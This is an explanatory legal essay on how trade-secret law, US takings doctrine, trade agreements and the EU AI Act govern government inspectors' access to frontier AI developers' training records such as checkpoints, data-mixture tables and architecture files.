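# Trade secrets and confidentiality in government inspection of frontier AI training

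## What an inspector would see, and when it is a trade secret

A company that trains a large AI model keeps a private record of how it did so, and governments have begun to ask for parts of that record. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test the most capable ones. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and works through voluntary agreements. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier developers, guard their training records because a rival who read them could skip months of costly work. Trade secret law and secrecy rules in other statutes determine whether an inspector may read the records anyway, and who else may learn of them afterwards.

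### What a training run leaves behind

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, software feeds the model text in small pieces (tokens), measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A long run uses thousands of chips for months and produces many records. An architecture file specifies how many layers the model has, how wide they are, and how they connect. The data mixture lists the sources of training data, with the proportion and order in which the run uses each. Hyperparameters are the settings of the training process, such as how far the weights move at each step, and a loss curve shows the prediction error over time. Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved at different points in the run, often with the rest of the training state. There are also records of failed runs.

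Frontier developers now publish little of this. OpenAI disclosed the composition of GPT-3's training data but not GPT-4's, as the digital-policy group Open Future notes in *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024). Open research projects are a better guide to what the files look like. The release accompanying *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of experimental language models, contains 386 full training states, the order of the data and the configuration of every run in the study. Anyone can load one of those states and continue training from it. *Placement Is Free, Composition Is Not* (2026), which describes a Korean open model, adds a complete training log and a data recipe with sources, token counts and weights. Readers can use the log to check whether the loss curves fit the claims made for the model, and an inspector would want it for the same reason.

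*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) gives a public example of how failed runs can be recorded. It describes a project that used AI agents to search for better training methods and kept a results file with one row per trial. Each row gives the trial's hypothesis, the earlier trial it built on, its status, its score and the change from the previous best. The project adds new rows at the end and keeps the old ones, so the file includes failures as well as successes.

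Suppose an inspector asks a developer for three things from a run that is training a 100-billion-parameter model: the architecture file, the data-mixture table and the checkpoint from the halfway point. The checkpoint is far larger than the file and the table, which are a few kilobytes each and short enough for an expert to memorise much of either.

Its size follows from how large models train. The fast calculations use weights stored as 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each. The optimizer, the software that works out each adjustment, keeps more exact figures: a 32-bit master copy of every weight and two running averages for it, at 4 bytes apiece, or 12 bytes in all. On this basis Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, put a full snapshot at 14 bytes per parameter. For the model in the example, that gives:

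- weights only: 100 billion × 2 bytes = 200 gigabytes (GB)
- full training state: 100 billion × 14 bytes = 1.4 terabytes (TB)

*LLMTailor* (2026) gives the same ratio, with a checkpoint at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. Figures for real systems are close to this. *ExCP* (2024) reports up to 2.3 TB for a checkpoint of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, or about 13 bytes per parameter. Checkpoints also stay about the same size throughout a run.

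An ordinary 2 TB portable consumer drive can hold either version. The largest models now have trillions of parameters. At one trillion, the figures rise tenfold to 2 TB and 14 TB, so storing both versions would take several drives instead of one.

The weights alone, at 200 GB, are enough to run the half-trained model and test it. Resuming training smoothly also requires the optimizer state, because without it the error can jump when training restarts. The full 1.4 TB checkpoint includes that state, along with the run's position in the data and its learning-rate schedule (*FastPersist*, 2024). A rival with the full checkpoint, the architecture file, the mixture table and the same data could finish the run without paying for the first half. An inspector who only wants to test the model can ask for just the weights.

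### Three questions and three harms

Each of the three items raises three separate legal questions:

- May the government see it?
- Must the government keep it secret afterwards?
- May a member of the public demand a copy from the government?

Different statutes determine whether an agency can collect information, whether its officials must keep it secret, and whether the agency must release it to the public. An AI law might let an agency collect the data-mixture table, and the agency's officials might owe a general duty of secrecy. The agency might still have to release the table under a public-records law, which lets anyone request documents that government holds, unless one of that law's exemptions covers it.

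Trade-secret law mainly governs the conduct of thieves, rivals and departing employees, rather than disclosure to governments. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, leaves in force rules that require companies to give trade secrets to public authorities and rules that let those authorities later disclose them. It treats any acquisition that the law requires or allows as lawful, but does not release officials from secrecy duties under other laws. In Europe at least, a developer can reasonably ask who will hold its trade secrets and on what terms, but trade-secret status alone does not justify refusing an inspector's request.

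The developer's fears also take more than one form. Publication does the most complete damage, because it permanently ends a secret's protection against everyone. xAI, which makes the Grok models, raised this fear about California's Assembly Bill 2013, a law in force since January 2026 that requires developers to post summaries of their training data on their websites. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argued that rivals would immediately pursue any data sources they lacked.

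A leak to a rival or a foreign state reaches fewer people and is harder to trace. xAI also sued OpenAI over secrets that it accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of stealing. A San Francisco judge dismissed the suit in June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced the theft, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). So a company may be unable to show that a rival was responsible, even when it can name the person it suspects. US criminal law treats trade-secret theft for the benefit of a foreign entity as economic espionage, which carries a maximum prison term of 15 years, compared with 10 for ordinary trade-secret theft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*.

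The government might also use a secret for a purpose other than the one it was obtained for. An agency that received the checkpoint for a safety test might let a defence ministry adapt it, or pass the mixture table to officials who bring copyright cases. The secret would stay inside government, but the company would have lost control of it. Under the general terms of both American and European trade-secret law, a person who uses a secret in breach of a duty to limit its use acts unlawfully, even if nobody publishes it.

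A safeguard against one of these harms may be useless against another. For example, an exemption in a public-records law prevents newspapers from getting the mixture table through a records request, but it doesn't protect the table if an inspector's laptop is stolen.

### The definition, element by element

The main American definition stands in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), a section that Congress amended through the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It starts from almost any kind of financial, business, scientific or technical information, including designs, methods, compilations and code. The form is irrelevant. An inspector who memorises the architecture file has acquired the same information as one who copies it. Such information becomes a trade secret if it passes the tests that the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction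 from the federal appeals court that covers California, sets out as three elements:

- It is actually secret, meaning that people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.
- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- It has independent economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret.

Before 2016, whether information counted as secret depended on what "the public" knew. Congress then replaced "the public" with "another person who can obtain economic value" from the information, which in practice means competitors. A layer design that every competing laboratory already uses is therefore not secret, even if few members of the public have heard of it.

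The European definition has the same three parts. The information must not be generally known among, or readily accessible to, the people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and the person in lawful control of it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The wording follows Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. *Into Uncharted Waters* (Kilic, 2024) traces its history. The United Kingdom copied the definition into its regulations in 2018 and has kept it since leaving the European Union. Under the directive's preamble, information has commercial value if its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's scientific potential, business interests, strategic position or ability to compete. The preamble also excludes trivial information and the experience and skills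 that employees gain in the normal course of their work.

Trade secrets are one kind of confidential business information, which is any commercial information a company keeps private. Many laws protect this information even when it fails the tests above for a trade secret. For example, an email in which a manager complains about a late delivery of chips is confidential, but its secrecy gives the company no advantage over anyone. In an inspection, a statute would protect that email only if it covers confidential business information and not just trade secrets. The checkpoint would be protected in either case.

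An inventor who patents an invention must publish it, and in return receives a temporary exclusive right, even against someone who later thinks of the same thing independently. The owner of a trade secret has no such right, and both statutes permit independent discovery and reverse engineering, the study of a product to work out how it was made. Copyright arises automatically and needs no secrecy, but it protects expression, not facts. It covers the text of the training code, but it cannot stop anyone from using the fact that a quarter of the mixture was code. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports lawyers' view that companies turn to trade-secret suits partly because such protections are thin for AI. As Kilic notes, American law treats trade secrets as a form of intellectual property while European law grants no exclusive right in them, which bears on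 whether a government must pay for what it takes.

Frontier developers should have little trouble showing that they take reasonable measures to protect the three items an inspector would see. In its California motion, xAI listed confidentiality agreements for all employees, storage locations known only to those who need to know them, access that depends on a person's role and expires with the project, security alerts, and simulated breach drills. The checkpoint also meets the secrecy and value requirements, since no outsider can reconstruct the weights of an unreleased model and a rival would gain a great deal from them. An architecture file meets those requirements to the extent that it departs from published designs.

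The mixture table is the item that has come closest to a ruling. xAI claimed trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its methods of cleaning them, and pointed to its choice of mixture as part of their value. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the California law. He accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but found xAI's pleading too abstract, as Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, report. The company had conceded that many developers' datasets overlap. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), it had not alleged that its own were unique, that they were larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. xAI appealed. The Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18, 2026 and had published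 no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

That defeat has limited bearing on inspections, because the California law calls for a high-level summary. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) explains that summaries make weak secrets because general descriptions give little away, while specific "nuts and bolts" details let a competitor copy the work directly. For example, a developer can admit that it filters its data without revealing its filtering rule. The inspector in the example wants the table itself, with every source and proportion, and the claim to secrecy is much stronger for that level of detail.

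### Where the definition strains

The proportions and order of the datasets in the table can be a trade secret even if every dataset is public. Open Future argues that datasets anyone can download arguably cannot count as secret, and that the same probably goes for open-source tools that clean them. That seems right for each dataset on its own. But the European definition also covers information that is secret in "the precise configuration and assembly of its components", and xAI's motion cites an American decision that public information from different sources, combined in a novel way, can be a trade secret. The proportions and order would not qualify if the developer had copied a published recipe unchanged. For example, the *SwaFlow* models were trained on a public corpus called Dolma 3 Mix. A company that used the same mixture would have no secret in its composition, though its choice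 of that mixture might still be one.

Knowledge of what failed can meet the definition of a trade secret. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists "knowledge of what does not work" among the things an AI company could protect. If a log shows that forty runs with a certain setting all collapsed, a reader can avoid the cost of repeating them. The American definition also supports protection because it covers potential as well as actual value. However, this knowledge can be hard to separate from personal skill. A file of failed trials can be a trade secret, but an engineer's general sense that some kinds of setting end badly belongs to the engineer. An inspector who reads the file will absorb some of both. If that inspector later joins a rival, misuse would be very hard to prove, because the rival would simply skip certain experiments and leave no record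 of doing so.

A safety testing procedure can qualify as a trade secret. Hattingh's example is a novel and efficient test that a competitor could rebuild from its basic premise alone. A test result may also qualify if it reveals a technical achievement, such as a capability that no rival's model has. If the result shows that the model gives dangerous answers, its secrecy is valuable mostly because customers and the press would react badly. This probably does not count as value from secrecy under American law, which depends on what others could gain by knowing or using the information. The European preamble gives the developer a better argument because it refers to harm to business interests. In either case the result is confidential business information until someone releases it, but developers have an obvious incentive to call embarrassing results trade secrets.

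Even the fact that a training run is under way can be a trade secret. Hattingh points out that the pursuit of a particular capability may itself be a trade secret if the company treats it as one and would lose an advantage through disclosure. A rival that learned a competitor had started a very large run could bring forward its own release. The secret lasts only while staff, chip suppliers and data-centre operators keep quiet, and it ends when the company announces the model or an executive talks about it publicly. An inspector's request for a halfway checkpoint reveals that there is a run and roughly how far it has got, so the inspector's letters, diary entries and travel claims may need the same protection as the checkpoint itself.

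The last difficulty is that outsiders can work out some facts about training from a model's answers. A model that writes good Icelandic must have been trained on Icelandic text, and one that has no information about events after a certain month was probably trained on no later data. If a competitor could establish such a fact with a few questions, it is readily ascertainable and therefore not a trade secret. A fact that takes months of skilled probing to establish remains a trade secret for the time being, but anyone who extracts it by lawful testing may use it, because the United States Code excludes reverse engineering from "improper means". The European Union's directive likewise allows people to observe, study and test a publicly available product, although developers can restrict this by contract, including in their terms of service.

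None of this applies to the halfway checkpoint of an unreleased model, because outsiders have nothing to test. They learn little more once the finished model is released. Its answers may hint at what went into the training mixture, but they will not reveal the proportions, and only the developer and anyone who has inspected the checkpoint will know its weights.

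## Whether a government may demand a company's secrets

An American developer that wants to keep the halfway checkpoint, the mixture table or the architecture file from an inspector can appeal to the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment forbids government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and lawyers call such an appropriation a taking. For training records, the argument has four steps:

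1. A trade secret is property.
2. Disclosure destroys it.
3. The owner invested in it with a reasonable expectation that it would stay secret.
4. The government therefore owes compensation.

A developer that wins this argument usually wins money. The clause makes the government pay for what it takes, but doesn't forbid the taking.

### Property, loss and expectation

Courts readily accept that a trade secret is property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects a trade secret to the extent that state law treats it as property. The fullest recent discussion comes from two Ninth Circuit judges, Koh and Bea (2025), in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*. The case concerns an Oregon law that requires drug makers to explain large price increases to a state department. The department publishes the reports but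 withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. Judge Koh, who wrote the main opinion, noted that Oregon's tax code lists trade secrets as intangible personal property. She also cited a 1987 Supreme Court statement that confidential business information has long counted as property. A developer might therefore argue that even records that fail the trade-secret tests are property.

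Publication plainly ends a secret. The developer would like a court to hold that such a total loss is automatically a taking, or a taking "per se", regardless of what the owner expected. Koh refused for three reasons. First, the Supreme Court weighed several factors in Monsanto's case, the only one in which it has considered a taking of trade secrets. Second, the rule on total loss comes from a dispute about land, in which the Court said that owners of personal property ought to know that new regulation might make it worthless. Third, a disclosure may leave a secret some of its value, depending on how much the state reveals. Hattingh knows of no case in which anyone has won a per se claim over a trade secret.

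Courts therefore use a test from *Penn Central* (1978), a case about building over a New York railway station. They consider how far the rule upsets the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, how much economic damage it does, and the character of the government's action. An article in Lawfare calls the meaning of that last factor "often mysterious" and notes that few decisions apply the test to trade secrets. In the leading decisions, the result has depended mostly on what the company had reason to expect.

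### Monsanto's pesticide data

Monsanto could not sell a pesticide until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had registered it, and to get a registration it had to submit expensive research on the product's effects. Congress twice changed the terms on which the agency held such research. The Supreme Court gave a separate answer for each period:

- **Before October 1972.** The pesticide statute did not say what the agency could do with the data. The Court found no reasonable expectation of secrecy, because the public had long worried about pesticides and government had long regulated them. There was no taking unless the agency had given an explicit promise.
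- **October 1972 to September 1978.** The statute let companies mark material as trade secrets. It promised that the agency would not publish that material, or use it to judge a competitor's application, without the company's consent. Breaking the promise would be a taking.
- **After September 1978.** The amended statute warned applicants that the agency could use their data for other applications and publish health and safety findings. A company that applied anyway had accepted those terms in exchange for the registration. There was no taking.

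Whether the same kind of research had constitutional protection depended on when Monsanto submitted it. A general law, the Trade Secrets Act, already made it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' secrets without authority. The Court did not think this law protected research submitted in the earliest period, because it penalizes officials but does not guarantee companies confidentiality.

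Two further points in the decision matter for AI inspections. The middle-period promise covered use as well as publication, so the agency could breach it by consulting Monsanto's research on a rival's behalf, even without showing it to anyone. A developer whose checkpoint went from safety testers to a defence ministry could make a similar complaint if the law under which it delivered the checkpoint had limited how the checkpoint could be used. Monsanto had also asked the courts to stop the EPA, but the Supreme Court ruled that a company that can sue the United States for compensation after a taking cannot block the taking beforehand.

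### Expectations without a promise

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, found a reasonable expectation of confidentiality even though no statute had promised it. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand and allowed officials to publish the lists if that could reduce risks to public health. The court struck the law down. Hattingh explains that the court inferred the expectation from an American legal tradition of letting tobacco companies keep their recipes secret. The state argued that the companies had accepted the terms by choosing to sell there, as Monsanto had by seeking registration after 1978. The lead opinion rejected this comparison on the ground that permission to go on selling an ordinary lawful product is not a benefit for which a state can demand a company's secrets in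 exchange.

That reasoning would help a frontier developer, which in most places needs no licence to release a model. The Ninth Circuit has been less favourable to companies. In the Oregon case, Judge Koh wrote that companies have weaker expectations in an industry with a long history of regulation, and she traced federal regulation of medicines back to 1906. Drug makers had marked more than 10,500 items as trade secrets by the end of 2023, and the state had published none of them. The companies challenged the whole law instead of waiting for a disclosure, so they had to show that every possible use of the public-interest exception would be a taking, and they could not.

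Koh said that a claim over a particular disclosure would depend on its own facts, so PhRMA (2026), the trade association that brought the case, overstated the ruling when it told the Supreme Court that a drug maker can never claim a taking under it. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day*, the association's petition asks whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack reasonable expectations in their trade secrets, a question that AI companies care about. xAI filed a supporting brief in March 2026. In *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, Morgan (2026), who sides with the drug makers, summarises its warning that if Oregon's law stands, a state can demand any information it thinks consumers might find interesting. Moreno (2026) reported in *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* that in June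 the Court asked the federal government for its views on whether to hear the case.

### Showing a secret to an inspector

These disputes were about publishing secrets or using them for a competitor's benefit. If an inspector uses the mixture table only to check safety and tells nobody what it contains, rivals still don't know the proportions, so the table remains a trade secret and keeps nearly all its value. Under the *Penn Central* test, the economic damage is slight, and a safety check has an obvious public purpose. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, likewise thinks that laws are less exposed to takings claims when they direct reports to regulators and limit their release.

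Requiring a company to admit inspectors may also be a taking of property, apart from any demand for its secrets. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California took property when it forced farms to admit union organisers. But it added that health and safety inspections will generally not be takings when the government requires access as a condition of a permit or similar benefit. A law that licensed large training runs on condition of inspection could rely on that exception more easily than one that just ordered developers to open their data centres.

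The question is harder when the rules change. Suppose a developer delivers a checkpoint in 2027 under a statute that promises secrecy, and in 2029 the legislature allows the agency to publish whatever it holds. Under Monsanto, whose middle period closely matches this example, the developer has a strong claim to compensation for the 2027 checkpoint but a much weaker one for a checkpoint it delivers in 2030, after reading the new terms. If the 2027 statute had said nothing about secrecy, the developer might have no claim for either. Baker Botts' *When Algorithms Meet Regulators* advises companies to seek explicit assurances, because sharing a secret with an agency does not automatically protect it.

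An agency might also change its rules to allow disclosure without a new statute. The Trade Secrets Act bans only disclosures "not authorized by law", and Baker Botts warns that a regulation requiring transparency could provide that authorization. But in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a regulation can do so only if Congress gave the agency power to make it and the agency followed the proper procedure. An official therefore could not release the mixture table by rewriting an internal policy.

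Confidential inspection is easier to defend legally than compelled publication, but how much easier depends on the terms in force when the developer hands over its records. A promise in the statute itself protects the developer better than an official's letter, and it should restrict how the government uses the records as well as whether it releases them. Even then, compensation may not make up for a leak. It could arrive years after rivals had copied the weights, and the developer would have to prove what the secret had been worth. The likely size of the compensation might restrain the government more than the lawsuit itself.

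### xAI v. Bonta

The first federal ruling on an AI transparency law concerned publication. The summaries that California's AB 2013 requires must cover twelve topics, including the sources of the datasets, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. The law applies to systems released since January 2022 and has no exception for trade secrets. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025. It made three claims:

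- The law takes its trade secrets without compensation, either per se or under the *Penn Central* test.
- The law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment.
- Terms such as "high-level summary" are too vague to obey.

On the takings claim, xAI said it had developed its data methods with no reason to suspect a state would make it reveal them. Hattingh finds this unconvincing because California already makes companies disclose the chemicals in cleaning products and cookware, and nobody investing in AI in its early years could reasonably assume it would stay unregulated. He thinks xAI's argument is stronger for models already on the market when the law passed, since the company cannot now choose to withhold them from Californians.

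California answered that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI had not identified any specific secret it would have to publish. It defended the summaries as factual information that helps people compare products and judge where a system may be biased. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries. Sokhansanj points out that if the attorney general accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's, xAI will have to explain why its own would reveal so much more.

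AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* sets out Judge Bernal's reasons for refusing, on March 4, 2026, to suspend the law. He found the takings claim too abstract and noted that xAI could seek payment later through an inverse condemnation suit, in which an owner sues for compensation for property the government has already taken. The speech claim failed under intermediate scrutiny because he found that the state had a substantial interest in informing consumers and had demanded no more than it needed. The vagueness claim failed because the statute lists the topics a summary must cover, and xAI had understood the statute well enough to challenge it. Loring (2026) stresses that the judge did not declare the law constitutional, but held only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief.

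On appeal, xAI wants the Ninth Circuit to apply strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that it has a compelling interest and that its rule closely fits that interest. California asks for the lenient standard that courts use for purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures. At the November hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends, Popular AI reports. The proceedings before Judge Bernal are on hold until the Ninth Circuit rules, but developers must still publish their summaries in the meantime.

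The speech claim could matter more to inspectors than the property claim, because a government that loses on takings can pay compensation, but one that loses on speech must usually drop the demand. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI would also endanger other states' AI laws. Confidentiality alone would not remove this problem under the view Judge Bea took in his dissent from the speech ruling in the Oregon case. He argued that courts should look at the content of compelled speech, not at whether it goes to consumers or to an agency. He relied on a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision in favor of the social media company X, which California had required to report how it defined and moderated hate speech and similar material. The court held that such reports would reveal a company's opinions and reasons, and that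 the state probably could not compel them.

Checkpoints and tables of proportions contain no opinions, so this argument is weaker against an inspector who copies existing files like these than against one who orders a developer to explain in writing why it accepted a certain risk.

### Whether redaction rights bind later legislatures

Several state AI laws and bills let developers remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish. Hattingh argued in 2025 that generous rights to do so could limit what later legislatures can require. If the law protects every claimed trade secret, even where catastrophic risk is at stake, developers will come to expect that protection to continue. When a state later demands more, they can argue that the demand is a taking because they reasonably expected secrecy. He cites the tobacco ruling to show that courts may find such an expectation even without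 an explicit promise. He proposes adding a public-interest exception to the laws now, so that a company cannot withhold information the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk.

The best reply starts from the last period in Monsanto, which shows that a legislature can apply new terms to whatever companies submit after it announces them. Monsanto's earlier protection did not carry over to its later research. A right to redact one public document also exempts a developer only from a particular duty, and does not limit what the state may require in future. Hattingh's own criticism of xAI supports this reply, because if a company could foresee regulation when almost none existed, it can certainly foresee amendments to a new and much-debated statute.

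This reply works well for models that developers have yet to build, but less well for methods they already use. Monsanto handed over its data, so the Court could look at the law on the day of submission. A developer that has redacted its filtering rule has not handed it over, and a court would probably look instead at the law in force when the company developed the rule. If the company developed the rule in 2026, under a statute that respected all trade secrets, and still used it in 2031, a new duty to publish would apply retroactively to an investment made on the old terms.

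The Oregon decision suggests that Hattingh's remedy would work. Judge Bea disagreed with his colleagues about speech but joined them in rejecting the takings claim, because Oregon's trade-secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception, so no company there could reasonably count on absolute protection. A legislature could easily add a sentence reserving the power to require more, and the state could leave that power unused, as Oregon has. The danger Hattingh describes is real but mostly concerns public disclosure. If a later law let inspectors see the redacted passages in confidence, the secrets would be preserved and a takings claim would be much weaker.

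### Lawful government activity and confidential reports

Developers cannot rely on the main federal trade-secret statute where their constitutional argument falls short. The Defend Trade Secrets Act allows owners to sue people who misuse their secrets. But Section 1833 of Title 18 of the United States Code provides that the title's trade-secret chapter does not prohibit "otherwise lawful activity" by federal, state or local government, or give anyone a right to sue over it. The drug makers in the Oregon case argued instead that the federal statute overrode the state's disclosure law. The trial judge rejected that claim, although he accepted their arguments on speech and takings.

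The words "otherwise lawful" limit this protection. Under section 1833, an agency acting within its powers does not commit trade-secret theft by doing so. But the section does not excuse a taking, and it gives an inspector no power to enter a laboratory or demand a file. That power must come from another law.

The same section protects individuals who report wrongdoing. A person is immune from civil and criminal liability under trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets in court papers filed under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors. An employer that leaves it out of a worker's agreement cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from that worker under the Act.

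An engineer who believed that a developer had lied to a regulator about its tests could therefore give that regulator the relevant log. The engineer could not post the log online or hand it to a journalist and claim the same immunity, and breaking into a system to get it would still be unlawful. The most serious gap for AI comes from the phrase "violation of law". An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous, but knows of no rule that the company has broken, is not immune. How far the immunity protects engineers depends on how many safety duties legislators have enacted.

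The European directive on trade secrets is somewhat broader. It also excuses people who reveal "misconduct" or "wrongdoing" to protect the general public interest, even if nobody has broken a law.

### Source code in trade agreements

Governments have also limited their own powers by treaty. Since the 2010s, trade agreements have included clauses to stop countries from demanding foreign companies' source code, the text that programmers write, in exchange for market access. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact, bars its members from requiring access to the code of mass-market software as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since 2020, extends the ban to algorithms expressed in source code. The 2020 trade agreement between the European Union and Britain also contains a ban.

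The exceptions for regulators vary in breadth. Under the USMCA, a regulator or court may require a company to hand over code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, if there are safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. That would cover an inspector's request about one training run, but it is less clear whether it would cover a standing rule that every developer must deposit its code before release. The agreement between the EU and Britain has exceptions for courts, competition authorities and regulators concerned with users' safety online, and it also incorporates general exceptions for purposes such as public safety. A regulator worried about sabotage inside a laboratory, before anyone has used the model, would have to rely on those general exceptions.

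The clauses protect the three items in the example less than their wording suggests. An architecture file may well be source code. A checkpoint consists of numbers that a training process produced and nobody wrote, and a data mixture is a list. Neither is source code in the ordinary sense, though a developer could argue that both express an algorithm. The clauses also protect only software whose owners come from another member country, so an American company cannot invoke the clause in the agreement between the EU and Britain against the EU. Governments generally enforce the clauses, so a company has to persuade its own government to complain.

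Trade agreements may have the most influence while officials are drafting a law. Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, used a freedom-of-information request to obtain internal European Commission documents about the draft AI Act. According to *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, the Commission's trade department had made several requests to the department writing the law. As a result of a digital trade agreement, the draft gave public authorities and outside auditors less access to the source code of AI systems, without any foreign government having to bring a case.

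In October 2023, during digital trade talks at the World Trade Organization, the United States withdrew its support for a ban on government demands for source code. It had done more than any other country to spread such clauses, but said it wanted room to regulate technology at home. The existing agreements remained in force.

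## The European Union: wide access with a legal duty of secrecy

The European Union's AI Act gives officials access to developers' secrets and restricts what they may do with them. The AI Office can demand documents about a general-purpose model and, in some circumstances, access to the model itself. The Act does not let developers refuse on the grounds that the material is a trade secret. Its scope clause, shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any company that places such a model on the Union's market, wherever the company has its headquarters, so American developers with European customers have to comply.

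### From documents to the model

Developers must write technical documentation for their models and keep it current. It explains how they trained and tested each model and what their evaluations found, and the AI Office can ask for it at any time. Annex XI to the Act lists the minimum contents, which include the architecture, the number of parameters, the origin of the training data and the methods of cleaning it. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 53* exempts developers of open-source models unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. National regulators can have the AI Office request documents for them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission requires developers to submit documents through EU SEND, a platform that keeps files confidential and unaltered.

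If the documentation leaves gaps, *Article 91* of the Act allows the Commission to formally request any further information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information wanted, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. The developer's lawyers may answer for it, but the developer remains responsible for any errors.

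The most intrusive power is to evaluate a model, under the European Commission's *Article 92*. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, a committee of the member states. It may then evaluate a model if the answers to its information requests were not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk to the Union. An investigation of systemic risk doesn't require an earlier request, so the AI Office could go straight to evaluating a frontier model, for example after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. The Commission can ask for access through an API, which lets programs send a model questions and receive answers, or through other technical means "including source code".

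The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access or giving a false answer. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission gained these enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU amended the AI Act shortly before the powers took effect, through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems but did not affect the powers over general-purpose models, according to WSGR Data Advisor. The Commission's consolidated text of July 27, 2026 marks no change in Articles 53, 91 or 92. EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the same text. In it, Article 55, which adds duties for models with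 systemic risk, still applies the Act's secrecy rules to whatever officials obtain under that article.

### Secrecy, security and deletion

Article 53(7) requires officials to treat the documentation they obtain, including trade secrets, in accordance with Article 78. That article, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, binds the Commission, national regulators and anyone else who helps to apply the Act. They must protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code. The authorities have three further duties:

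- They may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess risk and exercise their powers.
- They must protect the data with "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures.
- They must delete it as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

These promises are written into the statute, as was the promise that protected Monsanto's research. Article 78 protects developers best against publication. How well it protects them against leaks depends on what counts as adequate security, for which it sets no standard. Deleting data also does not remove what an expert has memorised.

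Developers have less protection against government reusing their secrets for another purpose. Article 78 doesn't expressly limit data to the purpose of the original request, although the duty to delete data suggests such a limit. Suppose the AI Office asks for the mixture table to investigate a safety risk and then notices a dataset that the developer may have copied unlawfully. The office also enforces the Act's requirement that developers have a copyright policy. A request under Article 91 must state its purpose, so the developer could object that copyright was not part of it, but it is unclear whether that objection would succeed.

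Officials may also share secrets lawfully. Article 78 does not stop authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings. The Commission and member states can share confidential information with regulators outside the Union if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. A regulator on another continent could therefore receive test results that a Californian company gave to the AI Office. The duty to protect trade secrets also does not apply in cases that the Trade Secrets Directive exempts, which include exercising press freedom and exposing wrongdoing.

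### How deep an evaluation can go

Article 92 gives little detail on what "access" means in practice. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, 2026, provides more. Its Article 2 allows the Commission to request access to the model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. Officials may also inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. Access can include every level that the company gives its own employees, and the regulation does not limit access to those levels. At a company that ties access to each employee's role, as xAI says it does, an inspector with all levels of access could see more than any single engineer.

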